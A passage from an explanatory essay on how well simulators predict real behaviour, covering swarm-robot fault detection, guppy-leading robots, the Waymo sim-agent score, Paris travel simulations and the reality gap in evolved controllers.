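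With smoothing, a five-second period did much better than guessing but was too short for the slow wheel's effect to show clearly. A ten-second period was almost perfect, and a threshold of 57 mm gave the highest detection rate possible without false alarms. A 15-second period did much worse because drift at the wall caused more false alarms.

A rough calculation shows why both shorter and longer periods did worse. It assumes that the e-puck's wheels are 5 cm apart and that the robot meets the wall every 20 seconds. The second column gives the smallest slowdown of one wheel that would put the robot 57 mm from its predicted endpoint on open floor.

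| Period | Smallest detectable slowdown | Periods that include a wall contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 34% | 25% |
| 10 s | 8% | 50% |
| 15 s | 4% | 75% |

Extending the forecast from 5 to 10 seconds makes the detector four times as sensitive, since the effect of a motor bias grows roughly with the square of the time. Extending it to 15 seconds only doubles the sensitivity again, and at that length three quarters of the predictions depend on the faulty sensor model.

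The ten-second result comes from one robot, one fault and one arena. The team chose the 57 mm threshold on the same data they used to score it, so it would probably perform worse on new runs. They expected the best period to differ for other faults.

### The cost of false alarms and missed faults

A false alarm can lead an operator, or the swarm itself, to act against a healthy robot. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), simulated robots used vision to judge which of their neighbours were faulty. In a swarm of 40 with no faults, each robot wrongly flagged between one and two neighbours on average, or 10% to 20% of those around it. These mistakes distorted the information the robots used to decide how to move, and the distortion spread through the swarm.

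Missed faults can also do harm, so it is doubtful that a fault is harmless if it is too subtle to tell apart from healthy behaviour, as Millard and colleagues assume. On open floor, a wheel that runs 5% slow puts the robot only about 34 mm from its predicted endpoint after ten seconds, well under the threshold. Each restart moves the simulated robot to the real robot's position and discards the error. After a minute, the real robot has turned almost 90 degrees off course without triggering an alarm.

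Tampering is harder to detect, because someone who alters a robot on purpose can keep each error just below the threshold. A detector could counter this by recording the direction of each error as well as its size. Six consecutive misses of 34 mm to the left are good evidence of a fault, even though none would raise an alarm alone.

### A controller with no memory

The controller's wheel speeds depended only on its current sensor readings, so the simulator needed only the robot's position and heading to start a rollout. Millard and colleagues chose a controller without memory because an observer who sees a robot at one instant can't tell which step its program has reached. They thought it might be possible to work out the step from the robot's recent movements, but did not attempt it.

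Millard's doctoral thesis, *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016), later showed how much this matters. Its simulated robots ran a program that switched between driving forward, avoiding neighbours and returning to the group. Each robot had to broadcast its current step in the program, a timer, the heading it was turning towards and how far it had turned. In one test, a robot drove normally but broadcast random values for all four. The detector classed it as faulty in 97% of checks (the median over 100 runs), because a simulation that started from the wrong hidden state nearly always ended with the robot in the wrong place.

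### From one robot to several

Millard had planned for each robot to forecast its neighbours' paths, but abandoned forecasting after the single-robot experiment. Every encounter between robots makes the outcome less certain, so the simulation would need more frequent restarts, which would hide small faults. A healthy neighbour could also swerve because of a robot beyond the observer's sensor range. If a robot had broken down, the simulation would still predict that it drove on and that an oncoming robot turned to avoid it. The oncoming robot might actually carry straight on, and the detector would then wrongly flag it as faulty.

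His revised method simulates the recent past instead of the future. Each robot records its neighbours' movements for five seconds and shares the recordings. To check one neighbour, a robot replays the recorded movements of all the others and lets the simulated controller drive only the robot under test. It does this 30 times and checks whether the real endpoint lies within the region that the simulated endpoints cover. The simulated robot therefore encounters its neighbours as they really moved, including any faulty ones, but every check needs its own set of simulations.

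Millard tested the method on ten simulated e-pucks, with 100 runs for each type of fault.

| Fault | Median detection rate |
|---|---|
| Both motors dead | 99% |
| One wheel at half speed | 99% |
| Random values broadcast as program state | 97% |
| Motors cutting out for two seconds at a time | 95% |
| Program jumping to random steps | 93% |
| No sensing of other robots | 80% |
| Blind spot of 90 degrees in front | 56% |

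The false-alarm rate was about 25%, which is high for a swarm in which most robots are healthy. If one robot in ten is faulty and the detector catches 90% of faults, checking ten robots once each produces on average 0.9 correct alarms and 2.25 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten are false. Millard suggested a majority vote over several checks. In one example, a vote over six checks removed every false alarm, but six checks take 30 seconds.

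These tests had no reality gap, because the "real" robots and the robots' internal simulations ran in the same simulator, ARGoS. False alarms became rarer as the observation window grew from one second to ten, whereas a 15-second period on the physical e-puck had produced more. Millard called the simulated result somewhat artificial and expected drift to reverse it on real robots. The method also needs very accurate tracking. The simulated position readings had a standard deviation of 1 mm, and at 5 mm the detector raised too many false alarms to be useful. An e-puck's own ranging hardware has a reported average error of 2.4 cm.

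### Looking for the odd robot out

Robots can also detect faults without a simulator, by comparing their neighbours. Millard describes an early version by Tarapore and colleagues, in which each robot reduces a neighbour's behaviour to a few features, such as whether it is moving, whether it is close to others and whether it turns in response to them. The robots treat rare combinations of features as signs of a fault, and the nearest robots decide by majority. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) tests a later version on seven real robots. They detected one another's faults reliably across three tasks and several kinds of sensor and motor fault, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during a run.

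This method has no reality gap and needs no copy of the controller, and unlike the replay method, it has worked on a physical swarm. However, it relies on most robots being healthy. If every robot in a fleet pulls to the left, none stands out, but a simulator with the right motor model could flag them all. Millard's replay method still had a median detection rate of at least 90% when six of the ten simulated robots were faulty. Comparing neighbours also fails when a fault looks normal from outside, such as when a robot is stuck circling in the middle of a tight group.

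False alarms can also be a problem without a simulator. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) used a model based on populations of artificial antibodies. The model's simplest version raised almost no false alarms in swarms of five or more robots, but one of the more complex versions had a high false-alarm rate at every swarm size.

### Simulated twins in 2025 and 2026

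Recent work often calls a simulation that runs alongside a physical machine a *digital twin*. In *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025) ran one beside a BlueROV2, a tethered underwater robot, in a water tank and sent both the same commands. The system learns how the robot and the twin normally differ, instead of restarting the twin to limit drift, and raises an alarm when the difference changes abruptly. For example, it learns to treat a constant error in the simulated drag of the water as part of the normal difference.

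A fault that develops slowly can become part of it too. The system updates the expected difference μ with each new difference r:

μₜ = (1 − α) μₜ₋₁ + α rₜ

The adaptation rate α lies between zero and one. If the difference grows by g at every update, μ eventually lags it by about g/α. With an α of 0.01 and an alarm threshold of 50 mm, a fault that grows by less than 0.5 mm per update never sets off the alarm. A smaller α would catch slower faults, but gradual changes in the current would then cause more false alarms. Choosing α therefore involves the same trade-off that Millard and colleagues found in the restart period.

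Buchholz and colleagues partly guard against this by updating μ only while an operator confirms that the robot is working normally, so the operator has to notice the slow fault. They report no detection or false-alarm rates. Their experiments measured how quickly an operator and two language models found the cause of a disturbance after the system raised the alarm.

A mismatch does not show whether the robot or the twin is at fault. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) separates two tasks that start from the same mismatch. Fault detection means looking for a problem in the machine on the assumption that the model is correct, while validation means checking whether the model still represents the machine.

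*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* used recorded data from a simulated walking robot to test whether a warning sign could replace a fixed schedule for restarting the simulation. The warning sign was a mismatch between the predicted joint angles and joint speeds. Restarting on this signal left 10% more error at the end of a 7.4-second prediction than the same number of restarts on a fixed schedule. The signal was no better than chance at detecting bad predictions.

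Comparing paths also works less well when a robot corrects its own course, because the controller's corrections mask the fault. *FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) compared robot motion with motor effort in simulation, using deliberately wrong forecasts instead of broken robots. One forecast, based on the wrong physics, stayed within 0.01 radians of the correct joint angles while a controller was tracking a path, but left 0.26 newton metres of torque unexplained. With exact measurements of the robot's state, unexplained effort separated wrong forecasts from correct ones by a margin 130 to 1,300 times larger than path error did under tracking. With noisier readings at video frame rates, the two measures agreed under tracking.

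The same idea could apply to the robot that a camera and controller held 2 mm from its line despite a motor bias. Comparing paths would show almost nothing wrong, but the controller must command a constant turn of 0.01 radians per second to keep the robot there, whereas a healthy robot on a straight line needs no such correction.

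## Predicting fish and road users that make their own choices

Fish and drivers have no program for a simulator to copy, so a modeller has to write rules for them or train a model on recordings of their behaviour. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) tests four models of the guppy, a small fish that swims in shoals. For each model, a robot learned in simulation to lead a virtual guppy and then used the same strategy on live guppies.

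### Four virtual guppies and a robot leader

The simplest of the four models, the follower, swims at constant speed towards its nearest neighbour. The zone model also swims at constant speed, but it turns away from a neighbour closer than 2 cm, lines up with one up to 6 cm away and approaches one up to 10 cm away. The force model adjusts both its speed and its direction to stay about 5 cm from its neighbour. The fourth model is a neural network trained on recordings of pairs of live guppies. It receives the distances to the walls and to the nearest fish, assigns a probability to each combination of speed and turn, and draws one at random according to those probabilities.

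Hocke and colleagues trained a separate controller on each model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. Each controller chose a new direction for the robot once a second and earned a point whenever the virtual fish entered a goal area. The team then tested the controllers in a real tank, one metre square, where a wheeled robot underneath used a magnet to pull a 3D-printed guppy through the water. Each controller had to lead a live female guppy back and forth between two opposite corners.

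A controller trained by trial and error learns whatever actions get a response from its virtual fish, even if a real guppy would not respond that way. Comparing the virtual fish with recorded paths could miss such errors, because the recordings contain no robot taking those actions.

Each controller had 18 simulated trials and 18 trials with live fish, all 15 minutes long, so the totals are directly comparable.

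| Model used in training | Goals, virtual fish | Goals, live fish | Average per trial, virtual and live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1,087 | 177 | 60.4 and 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Zone | 733 | 104 | 40.7 and 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Force | 917 | 378 | 50.9 and 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network | 212 | 232 | 11.8 and 12.9 | 7.8 |

The gap in the last column is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of trials. Each set has 18 trials, so one can calculate the distance by ranking both sets from fewest goals to most, pairing the trials by rank and averaging the differences.

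The gap equals the difference between the two averages for the zone and force models, and nearly equals it for the follower. These virtual fish were too easy to lead. For the neural network, the averages differ by only 1.1 goals, but the gap is 7.8, or about 140 goals over the 18 pairs. The live fish were ahead by a total of about 80 goals in some pairs and behind by about 60 in others, so comparing only the totals, 212 and 232, would miss most of the error.

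The controller trained on the force model led live guppies to the most goals, even though the force model was not the most realistic and its virtual fish responded far too strongly. The controller trained on the follower model had learned to swim to the goal and wait there, ignoring the fish, and even this worked 177 times with live guppies. The follower model is still a poor model of a guppy, because a whole shoal of followers would collapse into a single point.

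To check that the gaps came from the fish models and not from luck in training, Hocke's team also had each controller lead the other virtual fish. The gap was at most 1.2 when a controller led the model it had trained on, and between 7.9 and 47.5 when it led a different one. By this measure, the neural network differed from live guppies about as much as the two most similar models differed from each other.

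The ranking applies only to these versions of the models. The neural network had learned from guppies, but nobody had tuned the zone and force models to them. Both rule-based models were also designed for shoals, not for one fish and a robot.

### Why live guppies varied more

With every controller, the number of goals varied more between trials with live fish than between simulated trials. Some of this variation may be random, since a guppy may follow the replica on one occasion and ignore it on the next. If a fish reached each goal independently of the others and at a steady rate, the variance of the count would equal its mean, so an average of 13 goals would have a standard deviation of 3.6.

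Lasting differences between individuals would add to this variation. In a few trials the guppy stayed close to the replica, while in most it kept a wider range of distances. The neural network reproduced the more common behavior but not the close following. Suppose half the guppies average 20 goals and the other half average 6. The overall mean is still 13, but the variance rises to 13 + 7² = 62 and the standard deviation to 7.9.

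A fish's hidden state, such as fear or fatigue, can also change how it responds. The rate at which live guppies reached goals fell by 2.6% per minute, so it was roughly 30% lower in the last minute than in the first. Hocke and colleagues attribute this to fatigue and consider the decline small in practice. The virtual fish showed no decline, and none of the models reproduced the long periods when live guppies stay still.

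The experiment can't separate these causes, because the team compared trials without tracking individual fish across them. A guppy that ignores the robot for 15 minutes may be unsociable by nature, frightened that day, or as likely to follow as any other fish and have ignored it by chance. Testing each fish several times on several days would help, as repeated runs did for Kilobots. Differences between the fishes' long-run averages would then indicate lasting traits, and differences between one fish's days a changing state. The remaining variation within a day would be mostly chance.

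A modeller could measure a fish's lasting trait and assign it to the matching simulated fish, as they could with a Kilobot's motor bias. To predict behaviour that depends on a changing state, they would need fresh evidence, such as how long the fish has been still, and random choices would remain unpredictable.

### One recorded future for each traffic scene

Hocke's team could repeat its trials, but a traffic scene happens only once. If a recorded driver slows down to let another car merge, a simulated driver who keeps going isn't necessarily wrong, because the real driver might have done the same on another day. A score based on the distance between the simulated and recorded cars would count the difference as an error.

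*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public contest for simulated road users, with a score designed for this problem. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, provides a map and one second of recorded movement. Each simulator returns 32 rollouts of the next eight seconds, covering all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene. The current rules, on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, treat the task as matching a distribution, so a simulator does well if its rollouts together give a high likelihood to what really happened.

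Suppose that drivers in a certain situation yield 70% of the time, and that a simulator makes them yield in a share q of its rollouts. If the recorded driver yielded, the simulator gave that outcome a likelihood of q. If not, it gave the outcome a likelihood of 1 − q. Over many such scenes, the geometric mean of these likelihoods approaches

q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3

The logarithm of this expression is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), and its slope is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q). The slope is zero at q = 0.7, so the simulator scores highest when its drivers yield exactly as often as real ones.

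| Share of rollouts in which the driver yields | Likelihood if the real driver yields | Likelihood if not | Geometric mean over many scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.543 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.466 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Out of 32 rollouts, the best simulator would have the driver yield in about 22 and refuse in about 10. It scores 0.543 rather than 1 because it can't predict which drivers will refuse to yield.

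The challenge applies this principle to ten features. Four describe motion: speed, turning rate and the rate at which each of them changes. Collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision describe interaction. The other three are leaving the road, the distance to its edge and, since 2025, running a red light. The scoring program sorts the simulated values of each feature into bins and finds the share of values in the bin that contains the recorded one. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for a scene as

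score = Σ_d w_d [ Π_(a,t) P_d,a(k*_d,a,t) ]^(1/|V|)

Here k* is the bin containing the recorded value of feature d for agent a at time t, and P is the share of simulated values in that bin. V is the set of all agent-time pairs, so the expression in brackets, with its root, is a geometric mean over those pairs. The features are added together with weights w_d, and collisions have a larger weight than distances because they are critical for safety, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

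The final result is a plain average over scenes, which reduces the penalty for overconfidence. If each scene contained one yes-or-no event, a simulator whose drivers yielded the correct 70% of the time would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one whose drivers always yielded would average 0.70. Real scenes contain many agents and moments, and the geometric mean over them restores much of the penalty.

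### The best score so far

Ahmadi and colleagues reported the highest published score, 0.7867, in May 2026. To include entries from earlier years, they gave every simulator full marks for red lights, which raised the scores of comparable entries by about 0.001. Without this adjustment, their simulator would score about 0.786. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, July 2026) includes a table that uses the 2025 rules without the adjustment. The best simulator in that table, SMART-R1, scores 0.7855, so the two are practically tied. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards.

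In the table from July, a simulator that keeps every road user at constant velocity scores 0.3985. The real recording, entered as if it were a set of rollouts, scores 0.8330. The recording probably scores below 1 because the formula pools each agent's values over the whole eight seconds. A car that accelerates has speeds in several bins, so no single bin contains them all.

Even a perfect simulator should score lower than the recording, because its rollouts must also cover futures that could have happened but did not. In the yielding example, a copy of the recording would score 1 and the perfect simulator 0.543. The gap of about 0.047 between the best simulators and the recording therefore overstates how much the simulators could still improve.

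The leading simulators' scores now differ by less than 0.001, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that this plateau may partly reflect flaws in the score. Some of these simulators were also trained on the score. Ahmadi's team used it as a reward, which raised their simulator's score from 0.7804 to 0.7830 on a separate set of scenes. Rewarding the simulator for staying close to the recorded paths instead gave 0.7801. *UniMotion* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.7851 with rewards computed by the challenge's own methods. A small improvement in a score is weaker evidence of greater realism when simulators are trained on that score.

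### Rare events and new vehicles

A likelihood score is not very sensitive to rare events. If one driver in a thousand brakes hard for no visible reason, and a simulator makes this ten times too rare, the geometric mean falls by only 0.14%. Simulating a yielding rate of 50% when the real rate is 70% lowers it by 8%. For a safety test, the braking may matter more. Thirty-two rollouts are also too few to measure rare events, since even a perfect simulator would produce no examples of a one-in-a-hundred event in 72% of batches that size.

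A simulator can score well even when its drivers crash too often. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared SMART, a simulator trained on 52 days of human driving, with simulated drivers trained mainly against copies of themselves. SMART scored higher, 0.755 against 0.725, but had a higher collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks.

The score also leaves out some road users, because the official evaluation favours those that Waymo's sensors tracked for long enough. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds the rates of abnormal events among all moving agents. The scoring program also treats each feature separately. A simulator could have the right ranges of speeds and of distances between cars, but combine high speeds with short distances more often than real drivers do.

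For a company testing new driving software, the most serious omission is probably how other road users react to it. Waymo requires contestants to model its own car separately from everyone else, so that engineers could in principle insert a new version of the software. But the score measures how well the simulated Waymo car and the others imitate the recording, which doesn't show what the other drivers would have done if the car had merged earlier or braked later.

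In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse defines human-like driving as blending in statistically with human drivers. This definition assumes that software that blends in is more likely to work among real people. The guppy experiment tested the corresponding assumption with live animals, and three of the four models failed badly. A traffic simulator that has only imitated recordings has not passed such a test.

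### Simulated and observed journeys around Paris

Eight seconds is too short to test how people choose a route. In *Do simulated agents move like people?*, LaRock, Zhang and Hackl (2026) compared whole journeys, observed and simulated, in the Paris region. The 50,661 observed journeys came from a survey in which 3,320 residents carried GPS devices for a week in 2022 or 2023. The 53,716 simulated journeys came from an open simulation that gives artificial residents daily plans based on census and survey data. They placed all the journeys on the same road network and trained a simple statistical model to predict the next junction from the previous two.

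The predictions were correct about ten percentage points more often for simulated journeys than for observed ones, but the difference varied by mode of transport.

| Mode | Accuracy, simulated minus observed | Observed journeys | Simulated journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | +21 points | 2,728 | 10,947 |
| Car and other motor vehicles | +5 points | 24,636 | 22,861 |
| Walking | −1 point | 17,571 | 18,685 |
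| Bicycle and electric scooter | −27 points | 5,726 | 1,223 |

Of these four results, the one for cars is the best test of simulated route choice. Simulated buses follow fixed routes, while an observed bus journey may include some walking because LaRock and colleagues classified each journey by its main mode. The simulation moves walkers and cyclists directly from start to destination without a route, so the researchers filled in the shortest path. The bicycle result therefore doesn't show that simulated cyclists choose their routes more freely than real ones. It is also less reliable because there were few simulated bicycle journeys.

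The mix of modes also affects the overall figure. Buses account for 20% of the simulated journeys but only 5% of the observed ones. The four differences average almost zero when weighted by the number of observed journeys. This check is rough because long journeys contribute more predictions than short ones, but it suggests that part of the ten-point difference comes from the larger share of bus journeys rather than from simulated people being more predictable.

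It is clearer that the simulation lacks unusual journeys. Ninety-three observed journeys passed through more junctions than any simulated one. The observed travellers also used 45% of the network's junctions, while the simulated travellers used 36% despite making more journeys. LaRock and colleagues argue that adding randomness would not solve this, because a journey that is rare in the population may be routine for the person who makes it.

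### Learning a person's traits by provoking a response

An average, such as the 70% of drivers who yield, can also hide lasting differences between people. Every driver may yield with a probability of 70%, or two thirds may be cautious and yield 90% of the time while the other third are aggressive and yield 30% of the time. A score based on one encounter per driver can't distinguish these populations. But if a vehicle meets the same driver twice, the probability that the driver refuses to yield both times is 9% if all drivers are alike and 17% in the mixed population.

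Lu and colleagues built such differences into a traffic simulator. Each agent has four numbers that describe how strongly it favours safety, staying on the road, low speed and gentle acceleration. The simulator estimates them from the agent's recorded path, and users can change them to create, for example, a more cautious driver. This control came with a lower realism score of 0.7145. In an early version, a setting that favoured low speed made 76% of the agents stall. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the numbers represent a driver's real preferences. A few seconds of driving can't show whether a cautious manoeuvre comes from habit or a temporary state.

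A robot can learn more about people by acting and watching how they respond. Cautious and aggressive drivers may behave alike on an empty road, but if a car merges in front of them, they have to yield or refuse. In the mixed population, a single refusal raises the probability that the driver is aggressive from 33% to (⅓ × 0.7) / 0.3 = 78%. The probability that this driver will yield next time falls from 70% to 43%.

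In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a robot that applies this idea in crowds. They described personality by three numbers from an established psychological model and trained a neural network to predict how people with a given personality walk. The robot assigns probabilities to a set of typical personalities and updates these probabilities whenever it sees a person move. To choose a path, it samples several candidates, predicts how nearby people would respond to each, and calculates how uncertain it would still be about their personalities. It then weighs the expected information against the risk of collision and the progress towards its next destination.

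In simulation, this method reduced the error in the estimated personalities by 29% and the remaining uncertainty by 80%, compared with a robot that only watched. The benefit was greatest with few people. In a ring-shaped space, the method reduced the error from 3.46 to 1.67 with one person, but only from 2.13 to 1.85 with 100 people. In a dense crowd, people have to react to one another anyway, so a robot can learn almost as much by watching.

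Ji and colleagues also tested the method on 20 adults, who each steered a dot through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds and filled in a personality questionnaire. The robot classified each participant as aggressive or shy, and its classification matched the questionnaire for 14 of the 20. This is a modest result, because calling everyone aggressive would have matched it for 11. It is also unclear whether people steer a dot on a screen as they would walk through a real crowd.

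Provoking responses from people can bother them. The team had made the robot less intrusive for this test, but one participant in five still reported unacceptable behaviour by other agents in the game. The method also assumes that personality is fixed and is the only hidden influence on how someone walks, so a person in a hurry may appear to have an aggressive personality.

The estimates also depend on how accurately the robot models people. In one simulation, Ji's team replaced the neural network that moved the crowd with the older program the network had learned to imitate, while the robot continued to use the network for its predictions. The robot could still tell aggressive, normal and shy people apart, but errors in this design-time model made it greatly overestimate how aggressive the normal people were.

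## Choosing robot controllers by their simulated scores

Engineers often use a simulator to choose between controllers. The scores don't have to be accurate for this, as long as the controller that works best on real robots scores highest. A computer can try thousands of controllers in simulation, far more than anyone could test on real robots. But the more controllers it tries, the more of the winner's score tends to come from errors in the simulator.

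### How a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose that every controller's simulated score S is its real score R plus an error E. The errors average zero and don't depend on R, and both R and E follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_R and σ_E. If μ is the average score, the controllers with a simulated score of S have an average real score of

μ + (S − μ) × σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_E²)

When the two standard deviations are equal, only half of the winner's lead over the average is real. With an average score of 50 and both standard deviations at 10, picking the highest simulated score gives these results on average:

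| Controllers tried | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score | Best real score among those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 65 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | 89 |

The simulator's scores are accurate on average across all controllers, but the top-scoring controller's score is too high by 11 points after ten trials and by 27 after ten thousand. More searching still helps in this example, because the selected controller's real score keeps rising.

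Evolutionary searches keep the highest-scoring controllers, make slightly altered copies and repeat, so a trick that works only in simulation spreads through later generations. The Khepera controller that depended on turning exactly ninety degrees evolved this way. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *overfitting*, in which a program learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. Once a search has found most of the real improvements, further gains come mainly from the simulator's quirks, and the real score may fall while the simulated score still rises.

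### Nine evolutionary methods and twenty robots

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, measured the effect on swarms of 20 e-pucks. They compared nine methods that evolve neural networks, ranging from EvoStick, a deliberately basic one, to versions of three more advanced algorithms. Each network turns 25 inputs, mostly sensor readings, into two wheel speeds.

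Every method designed ten neural controllers for each of five missions, for a total of 450. In one mission the robots had to gather on one of two black areas, and in another they had to carry virtual items to a nest. Each design process could use up to 200,000 runs of the ARGoS simulator. The team then tested the controllers, unchanged, on real robots in an arena of 4.91 m².

The two baselines were RandomWalk and Chocolate. RandomWalk makes each robot drive straight until it meets an obstacle, then turn for a random time. Chocolate is an automatic method that combines six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, with six conditions for switching between them.

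In simulation, all nine evolutionary methods clearly beat RandomWalk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk. The few differences between the nine in simulation also disappeared, so the simulated scores did not predict which method would work best on the robots.

RandomWalk scored about the same in simulation and reality, so the simulator was reasonably accurate for a behaviour that nobody had optimised in it. The neural controllers faced the same simulator errors, but evolution had selected them for high scores with those errors present.

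Hasselmann and colleagues identified two likely errors in the simulation from the robots' paths. Simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Simulated robots also moved in orderly circles, but some real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, probably because their motors and sensors differed slightly. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together. The designers had added noise to the simulation, but ARGoS drew new values at every control step. Such noise can't represent a robot that always pulls to one side, as the measured Kilobot biases showed.

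The team attributes Chocolate's smaller drop to its limited choice of behaviours, which leaves fewer ways to exploit the simulator. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer possible controllers, because Chocolate also differs from the neural networks in other ways. People wrote its behaviours by hand, and its controllers can switch between states.

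### A second simulator in place of reality

People often explain such drops by saying that reality is more complex than the simulator. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2019), Ligot and Birattari tested this explanation without physical robots. They designed controllers in one version of the ARGoS simulator (A) and tested them in an altered version (B), which they call a *pseudo-reality*.

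B differs from A only in its noise settings. The wheel noise is three times as large, the light-sensor noise is 18 times as large, and a robot fails to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. The two researchers found these settings by trial and error, looking for a simulator that would reproduce an earlier result with real robots, in which EvoStick lost to Vanilla, a predecessor of Chocolate, after beating it in simulation.

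Scores dropped in B as well. For EvoStick's foraging controllers, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 10⁻⁶⁶. A difference between the two settings is enough to cause a drop, even if the second setting is no noisier or more complex. In a second experiment, Ligot and Birattari drew the test simulators at random from a range around A, which included some with less noise, and the scores dropped again.

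The altered simulator could also be a cheap way to test controllers before anyone builds or borrows a swarm. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) checked this on 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had run on e-puck robots. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions.

Simulator A, in which the controllers had been designed, had a typical error as large as the real score. Simulator B's typical error was about half the real score. A's error varied widely by kind of controller. It was typically about five times the real score for evolved neural networks, but only about 30% of the real score for modular controllers such as Chocolate's and for those written by people. B was hardly better than A for these last two kinds.

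The researchers also formed 43,520 pairs of controllers and checked how often each simulator picked the one that did better in reality.

| Simulator used for the test | All pairs | Both controllers of the same kind | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for the design | 47% | 45% | 51% |
| B, altered | 54% | 46% | 67% |
| One drawn at random from the range | 51% | 45% | 60% |

Tossing a coin would be right half the time if no two scores tied. B therefore helps in deciding whether to trust an evolved network or a modular controller, but not in choosing between two evolved networks. The median score over 30 or 50 random simulators gave the right choice in 53% of all pairs, and using 500 simulators gave slightly worse results. All the data come from one type of robot and one simulator, and some missions overlap with the two on which the researchers had tuned B.

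Ligot and Birattari tried designing controllers in B from the start, since it seemed to predict reality better than A, and tested 80 new controllers on real robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 81% of their simulated score when designed in A and 86% when designed in B, while Chocolate's lost 29% and 25%. Neither difference is larger than the uncertainty. B had been useful as a test because the search had not used it. Once the search ran in B, it could exploit B's errors instead of A's.

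### Wrong scores in the right order

A simulator can be a good basis for choosing between controllers even if all its scores are wrong. In this invented example, simulator 1 roughly doubles or quadruples every score, while simulator 2's scores are all within five points of the real ones.

| Controller | Real score | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45 | 90 | 40 |
| Q | 38 | 80 | 43 |
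| R | 20 | 70 | 22 |
| S | 15 | 60 | 13 |

Simulator 1 ranks the controllers correctly, so an engineer who uses it deploys P. An engineer who uses simulator 2 deploys Q, which scores seven points lower than P in deployment.

*Rank correlation* measures the agreement between two orders. If d is the difference between a controller's simulated and real ranks, and n is the number of controllers, Spearman's version is

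ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation, ρ, equals 1 when the orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Simulator 1 has a ρ of 1. Simulator 2 swaps P and Q, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

*Bridging the Simulation to Reality Gap in Robotics* (Vasios, 2024) includes the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* among measures of a simulator's predictive power. This is the ordinary correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of controllers, calculated from the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and about 0.98 for simulator 1 and 0.95 for simulator 2. A constant error in all the scores affects neither this coefficient nor the rank-based version, so an engineer can't use either to predict how well the chosen controller will do.

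A high correlation can also come mostly from easy comparisons. Nearly any simulator will rank very bad controllers last, but the engineer is choosing among the best ones. Simulator B, for example, correctly ranked 67% of pairs of e-puck controllers of different kinds, but 46% of pairs of the same kind.

A simulator's ranking of controllers can fail to predict their ranking in reality. For the four controllers that led guppies, the rank correlation between goals with virtual fish and goals with live fish is exactly zero, although four controllers are too few to estimate it well.

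*Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours* (Ellis, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a *rank reversal* with Kilobots. In one strategy, a leader guided a follower to the food along a line of stationary robots. In the other, a lone scout searched at random. In the largest arena, the pair was faster with physical robots, with a median time of 120 seconds against the scout's 157, but the scout was faster in simulation, at 259 seconds against 317.

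The reversal may be due to chance, because neither difference was statistically significant and the real pair made only five runs per arena. Ellis and colleagues found significant differences after adding runs together in 3,003 combinations, but the combinations reuse the same few runs, so they aren't independent evidence. The simulated scout also turned for five seconds at a time instead of two and a half, so part of the gap may come from the program.

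### A protection layer that the simulator lacked

A simulator can model friction or noise inaccurately, and it can also lack a whole component of the real system. The simulator lacked a component in an experiment from *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (March 2026), in which Kraus and Kuckling trained controllers for three TurtleBot 4s, wheeled research robots with a laser scanner and a bumper.

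The controllers learned by imitation. A person steered the simulated swarm for 51 seconds to demonstrate a mission. A neural network then learned to distinguish the demonstrations from the controller's behaviour, and the controller received rewards when the network classified its behaviour as a demonstration. Kraus and Kuckling also used demonstrations by controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For each mission, they trained five controllers from each source of demonstrations and tested each controller five times in simulation and once on the real robots.

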